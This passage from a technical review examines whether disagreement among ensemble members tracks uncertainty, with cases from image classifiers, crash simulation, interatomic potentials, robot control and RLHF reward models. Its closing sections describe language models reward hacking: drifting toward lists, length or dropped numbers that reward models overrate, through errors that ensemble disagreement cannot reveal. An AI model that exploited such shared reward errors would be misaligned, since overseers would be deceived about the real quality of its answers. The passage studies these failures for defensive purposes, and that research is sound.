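| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's prediction | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 0.924 |

The energy of an ensemble member is −log Σₖ exp(fₖ), where fₖ is the logit for class k. It is high when all the logits are low, so it measures how weakly that network responds to an image and does not depend on disagreement between members.

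Mutual information scored well above chance, so the members tended to disagree more on unfamiliar images. But it scored lower than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis attributed this to the relationship in the two-member example. Unfamiliar images often make each member uncertain, and uncertain members cannot have high mutual information. They argued that the ensemble helps mainly because its members miss different unfamiliar images, so averaging their uncertainty cancels some of the mistakes.

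Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a trained network was confidently wrong about them. This was presumably because the members were confident in different wrong answers. Xia and Bouganis noted a similar result for text, where measures of disagreement can detect when translation models confidently copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it. Disagreement is therefore most useful where the members' individual confidence is misleading, as it is for ReLU classifiers far from the data, but only if the members don't all choose the same class.

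### One larger network instead of an ensemble

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything to the uncertainty of the individual networks. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. The unfamiliar images showed the same classes as the training images but were newly collected photographs, came from other sources, or were artificially distorted, for example with blur or fog.

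The variance between members was higher on the unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The difference in variance almost disappeared, and the remaining gaps were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each network was more often uncertain about them.

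They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that predicted equally well. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance between their predictions, by the identity that Krogh and Vedelsby used for regression. So the variance at an image is the expected gain from using the ensemble there instead of one of its members.

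The larger network and the ensemble improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on newly collected photographs. Variance therefore seems to show where a larger network would do better, as it does in the later theory of Dern and colleagues.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy than single networks on unfamiliar images. They plotted the accuracy of many networks and ensembles on familiar images against their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed almost the same line as single networks, so their accuracy on familiar images predicted their advantage on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues still considered ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, since a single larger network that performs as well isn't always easy to train.

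This is good evidence that one larger network can replace an ensemble for moderately unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that the same is true far from the training data. Making a ReLU classifier larger doesn't fix its overconfidence there, whereas the members of an ensemble may at least pick different classes. A larger regression network without a variance head still outputs one number with no error bar.

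### What out-of-distribution benchmarks can show

The detection score depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty. If the standard deviation at every input fell to a thousandth of its value, the score would stay the same, but error bars based on those standard deviations would become useless. A good detection score therefore does not rule out a collapse in the size of the disagreement. A fall in average disagreement also does not imply worse detection, as Kirsch's digit networks show.

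Most benchmark images are also not far from the training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which usually lie between 0 and 1 before standardisation, so two images can be at most about 55 units apart. Suppose the pixel values vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the training photographs and 0.2 in photographs of house numbers. The typical distance between two training photographs is then √(3,072 × (0.25² + 0.25²)), or about 20, and the typical distance between a training photograph and a house number is about 18. Real pixels aren't independent, but the calculation shows that an image of an unfamiliar object can be as close to the training images as they are to one another.

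An RBF layer on top of a deep network depends on distances between features, which the detection score does not measure. A low score may mean that an unfamiliar image's features are so far away that the basis functions have decayed toward zero, or that the network has given the image almost the same features as a familiar one.

Benchmarks also count high uncertainty as correct for every image from another source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting such images, because it shrinks as the training set grows, while unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights, more training data narrowed the distribution and made detection worse, until it was almost as poor as with a single setting of the weights.

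A straight line through the origin shows why. If we measure it n times at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1 and no prior information about the slope, the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 10 is 10/√n. It is 1 after 100 measurements and 0.1 after 10,000, even though every measurement is at x = 1. The low uncertainty is correct if the function really is a straight line through the origin. The benchmark would count it as a failure either way, because it judges the uncertainty only by whether the input is unfamiliar.

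To test Gal's argument directly, one would take an ensemble whose members disagree near the training data, move the inputs steadily further away, and plot the variance between members against the distance. The closest experiments with image classifiers are the tests on scaled noise by Kristiadi and colleagues and the tests of anchored ensembles on noise by Pearce's group. Both groups reported the confidence of the predictions, not the variance between members.

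## Evidence from engineering, reinforcement learning and reward models

A detection score only ranks inputs, so anyone using a prediction still has to decide whether to act on it. A common rule is to act if the ensemble's variance is below a threshold and otherwise to defer, for example by running a slow simulation or asking a person. If the variance has collapsed, users following this rule will act on predictions when they should defer.

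### Acting when the variance is low

Suppose that acting on a prediction incurs a loss equal to its squared error, and that deferring incurs a fixed loss c. If the variance v(x) equals the expected squared error, the user minimizes expected loss by acting whenever v(x) is less than c. For the five single-bump networks from the first worked example, with c = 0.1, the ensemble's variance at x = 3 is about 0.000003, so the user acts. If the GP in that example has the right variance, the expected squared error there is about 1, ten times the loss from deferring.

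No threshold on the ensemble's standard deviation accepts the familiar inputs and rejects the distant ones, and a stricter threshold gives worse decisions. The standard deviation is 0.158 at the observation and 0.096 at x = 1, so a user who accepts only values below 0.1 defers at the observation and acts everywhere beyond x = 1.

Error bars that are too narrow by the same factor everywhere are easier to correct, because the user can estimate the factor from examples with known answers. The RBF ensemble's error bars need to be multiplied by about 1 at the observation but by more than 500 at x = 3, and the user can't infer this from examples near the observation.

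The rule also fails if the members share an error close to the training data. This failure needs a different remedy, because measuring an input's distance from the training set would detect distant inputs but not shared errors on nearby ones.

### A crash simulation

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, shows how narrow the error bars can be for familiar inputs. Chavare trained networks to replace a simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Each run of the simulation takes about 15 minutes. The 90 simulated designs differed only in the thickness of two steel parts, and 85 were used for training and five for testing.

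Ten networks with different random seeds predicted how far a point on the front of the beam moves over 101 time steps. The peak movement is about 180 mm. The error band was the ensemble's mean plus or minus two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of the true values.

| Test run | Average error of the members | Average width of the band | Time steps inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
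| 16 | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 5 | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 83 | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |

The average error was 2.89%, but the bands contained the true value only 42% of the time. Even in the better runs, much of the coverage comes from one training run that went wrong. Nine networks had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, and the tenth had an error of 6.69%. Nine identical predictions and a tenth 9 mm away would produce a band 11 mm wide.

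Distance from the training data does not explain the poor coverage. All 90 designs came from one sampling plan, with thicknesses of 1.4 to 2.6 mm for one part and 1.75 to 3.25 mm for the other. In the table as printed, runs 5, 33 and 83 exceed the 2.6 mm limit by up to 0.19 mm, while the two runs with the worst coverage are inside both ranges. The table's thickness columns may be swapped, in which case only run 16 is outside, by 0.05 mm. Run 37, with 6% coverage, is inside either way.

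Chavare attributes the failure to a bias that the members share. The problem is smooth and has only two design variables, so nearly every training run reached almost the same function, including the same mistakes.

A rule that accepted only bands narrower than 5 mm would accept runs 16 and 37 and reject the other three. Those two runs also had the lowest errors, so the rule would help an engineer pick out the more accurate predictions, but it would mislead anyone who treated the width of the band as a tolerance.

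Chavare also tested a single network with dropout active at prediction time. Its bands averaged 13.75 mm and contained the truth at every time step in all five runs, although its error was higher, at 4.50%. Chavare calls these bands well calibrated, but their 100% coverage is above the 95% target, and five runs measured at one point can't show whether the bands are wide in the right places. Scaling all the ensemble's bands by the same factor would not reproduce the dropout bands. Matching the dropout band on run 16 takes a factor of six, which would widen the ensemble's band on run 33 to 66 mm.

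### Carbon crystals under pressure

Distance from the training data does matter in models of the forces between atoms. These models, called interatomic potentials, predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which otherwise requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* comes close to directly testing Gal's argument, and also compares the ensemble members' disagreement with their prediction error.

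The researchers used about 4,800 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite). They built four ensembles of 100 models, one each using the bootstrap, different initial weights, dropout, and snapshots from one training run. They then squeezed and stretched diamond by up to 10% and graphite and graphene by up to 20%, and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones.

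As a crystal moved outside the range of the training data, the disagreement rose at first, though more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four methods and in all three materials. The failure was worst for diamond, whose test arrangements barely overlapped with the training data. Under stretching, diamond's predicted energy flattened out when it should have risen, and most of the true energies fell outside a band of one standard deviation.

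When disagreement rises and then falls as compression increases, a threshold on it can reject a slightly compressed crystal but accept a severely compressed one. The researchers concluded that disagreement can indicate that a model is extrapolating, but not how far.

The tanh units that were saturated in severely squeezed graphene gave more varied outputs with less squeezing, where the ensemble members' disagreement was high. But the same units were also saturated near the normal spacing, which the researchers took as evidence against saturation as the cause. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because training makes the members agree near that spacing whether or not the units are saturated. However, saturation has trouble explaining why the disagreement falls, since saturated members can settle at different values.

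A shared pretrained model is another source of false agreement in this field. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) trained several small prediction heads on the features of one frozen potential and measured how much the heads disagreed. On four of seven unfamiliar datasets of molecules attached to surfaces, disagreement was negatively correlated with the potential's error, so the heads tended to agree more where the potential was less accurate. With a potential and heads trained on more varied data, the correlation was negative on only one of the seven.

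The heads can't make up for what the shared features leave out. Schmid and colleagues also tried a method without an ensemble, which measures the distance from a structure's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. This distance correlated negatively with error on three datasets, and on one after the richer training. Since it failed almost as often as disagreement did, the features were probably part of the problem.

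Some researchers combine ensemble disagreement with a separate check against the training data. *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026) uses ensembles of eight models together with an "extrapolation grade", which compares each new structure with the reference dataset. With this approach, however, the software for one of the two model types ran out of memory on a dataset of more than 100,000 structures.

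Replacing the ensemble with an approximate Bayesian network may not be an improvement. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), deep ensembles did better than networks trained by variational inference on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty.

### Exploration and cautious planning

In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's variance also affects which data the agent collects. Suppose a familiar action always earns 0.1 and an untried action would earn 1. As in the Atari method of Osband and colleagues, the agent picks one ensemble member at random and follows that member's estimates. If the estimates for the untried action are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the agent tries it about 42% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that falls to about 2%. If every member's estimate is zero, the agent never tries the action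 and so never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

Ensemble members whose outputs fade with distance would all output zero for states far from those the agent has visited. Bootstrap members can also all output zero after seeing only zero rewards. Randomised prior functions that don't fade can help in both cases.

Some planners do the opposite and avoid uncertainty, usually because they learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't test their mistakes. Such a planner may rate each option by

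mean − β × standard deviation,

where β sets how cautious it is. Consider a delivery robot that loses reward for every minute it travels. A familiar route has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so with β = 2 its rating is −11. A second route lies far from the data, where an RBF ensemble outputs zero with no variance, so its rating is 0 and the robot takes it. With a standard deviation of 10 for the unknown route, as a suitable prior might give, the rating would be −20 and the robot would stay on the familiar route.

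The danger depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If familiar routes earned positive rewards, the same collapse would be harmless to this planner, because the planner would prefer those routes to ones with a predicted reward of zero.

A cautious planner can go wrong even if the variance keeps growing. The three ReLU members with slopes of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 have a mean of t and a standard deviation of 0.4t at distance t. With β = 2 the rating is t − 2(0.4t) = 0.2t, which rises without limit, so a planner that maximizes it moves as far from the data as it can. The rating falls with distance only if β is above 2.5.

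### A variance check before deployment

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) apply the threshold rule to robots. They train a controller in a simulator and use an ensemble to decide whether it is ready for the real robot. The ensemble's members are critics, networks that estimate the future reward of an action in a given state.

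They record an existing safe controller running in the target conditions and compute the critics' variance on the recording. If the variance is below a threshold set from familiar runs, they deploy the new controller. Otherwise, they train it further using domain randomisation, which here means varying the simulator's physical settings, such as mass and friction, over a wider range.

Danesh and colleagues do not rely on the critics to disagree by themselves. On data from newly varied settings, they add a term to each critic's loss:

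exp(−(Qᵢ − Tᵢ)² / (2δ²)),

where Qᵢ is critic i's estimate, Tᵢ is the target that ordinary training would pull it towards, and δ sets how far apart the two should be. The term is largest when the critic matches its target, so training pushes the critic away from it. But the term never compares one critic with another. If every critic overestimated by the same amount, the term would be small and the variance could still be zero. The method presumably works because critics with different initial weights move in different directions.

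It also assumes that the recording represents the target conditions, and that the disagreement the critics learn on varied settings carries over to settings they have not seen. Danesh and colleagues also assume a limit on how quickly rewards and movements can change from one state to another. From this they derive a minimum change in the correct values when the physical settings change, and they say the ensemble's variance "will reliably detect" that change. This doesn't follow, because the bound applies only to the correct values, and critics trained on the old settings could all keep predicting the old ones.

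The critics also receive only the robot's state and action, not its mass, so a heavier robot gives them unfamiliar inputs only if it moves differently.

In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with up to ten times its normal mass, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at each stage of training. Two earlier methods that penalise uncertainty during training, PBRL and RORL, did not. A third, EDAC, separated the masses well after one round of further training but rarely after the next. Lower variance under the target conditions was also associated with higher rewards under those conditions, which supports using variance as a check.

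Danesh and colleagues then tested a real four-legged robot. When training had varied its mass by up to 1 kg, the variance was above the threshold, so they rejected the controller. After further training with variations of up to 3 kg, the controller passed, and the robot carried a 3 kg load over three kinds of floor without failing. The trial supports the decision to deploy, but it doesn't show that the earlier rejection was necessary, because they did not try the rejected controller on the robot.

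These experiments change a robot's physics by known amounts, but they don't test how the critics behave at states far from all the training states. The critics' learned disagreement might not extend that far.

### Reward models and the search for high scores

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers, labelled to show which one people preferred, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this training can shift the language model towards answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. The training therefore favours answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when the scores rise while the real quality falls.

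An early response was to score each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model, which differed only in the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They compared the average score with the lowest score and with the average minus a multiple of the variance, both of which are more cautious. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement and to label the training data, and in some tests they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels.

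They first sampled up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and a penalty of that size lowered the quality of the answers.

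These are good results for members that share a pretrained model, but the test could only detect errors relative to the larger reward model. If the larger model overrated long answers, for example, the test would not detect that error.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ways of combining scores from one formula:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

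where r is the score, E is the average over the uncertainty about it, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For scores of 1, 2 and 3 with β = 1, it gives 1.69. If every member gives a score of 3, it gives 3 whatever the value of β. No choice among these rules can therefore penalise an answer that all the members overrate equally.

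### What a different pretrained model adds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much of the agreement comes from a shared pretrained model. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles of five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

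All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on answers chosen for their high scores. Models with the same pretraining overrated one another's top-scoring answers more than models with different pretraining did. When the largest reward models chose the best of many summaries, the summaries chosen by ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

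Some of this disagreement between reward models can be meaningless. Training on pairs determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so each model can add its own constant to every score for that question. The lowest of five scores then depends partly on these arbitrary constants. To limit this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

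Even with different pretraining, the ensembles left some reward hacks in place. In the data for a general assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, while other summaries doubled in length.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, and that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. This may explain the long summaries. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could learn to reward length and extend that trend to summaries longer than any it had seen. The members would then behave more like ReLU networks with similar slopes than like RBF networks whose outputs fade away from the data.

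Distance from the training data explains the bias toward lists less well. One in twelve answers in the preference data contained a list, so an answer with a list need not be far from that data. The bias looks more like an error that the ensemble members share about familiar material.

They also found that the reward models' overall rankings of the language model's answers became less similar as training moved it away from its starting point. The hacks survived anyway because the reward models agreed about particular features. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't plot disagreement against distance from the preference data, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

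### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

Recent methods still use disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when an ensemble disagrees or when human ratings vary. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models based on the same pretrained model, each trained on a bootstrap sample. It reports that conservatively training a language model to stay close to a reference model can fail to prevent reward hacking later, when the language model's answers become unfamiliar. The three reward models supply both the reward and the measure of uncertainty, so an error all three share can raise the reward without raising the uncertainty.

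Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is specific to model j. If these parts are independent and average to zero, then

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The disagreement does not contain c. The table shows two ensembles of five.

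| Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average score's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the disagreement would typically reject the ensemble in the upper row and accept the one in the lower row, even though the lower ensemble's error variance is five times as large. Adding members to the lower ensemble could not reduce its error variance below 1.

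Searching for high scores makes the shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors are Gaussian, the highest score among K answers exceeds that answer's true quality by at most √(2V ln K) on average, where V is the variance in the last column. With K = 12,500, as in the largest test by Coste and colleagues, the limit is 1.9 for the first ensemble and 4.4 for the second.

The scores alone can't determine c, because they would be unchanged if the true quality of every answer were lower by some amount and every model's error were higher by the same amount. Finding c requires comparing the scores with an outside judgement of quality.

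The choice of that judgement affects how large the shared error appears. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single reference judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the reward models, so it makes the estimate of shared error too high. A reference judge with the same faults as the reward models makes the estimate too low. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a separate language model not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking with the separate model.
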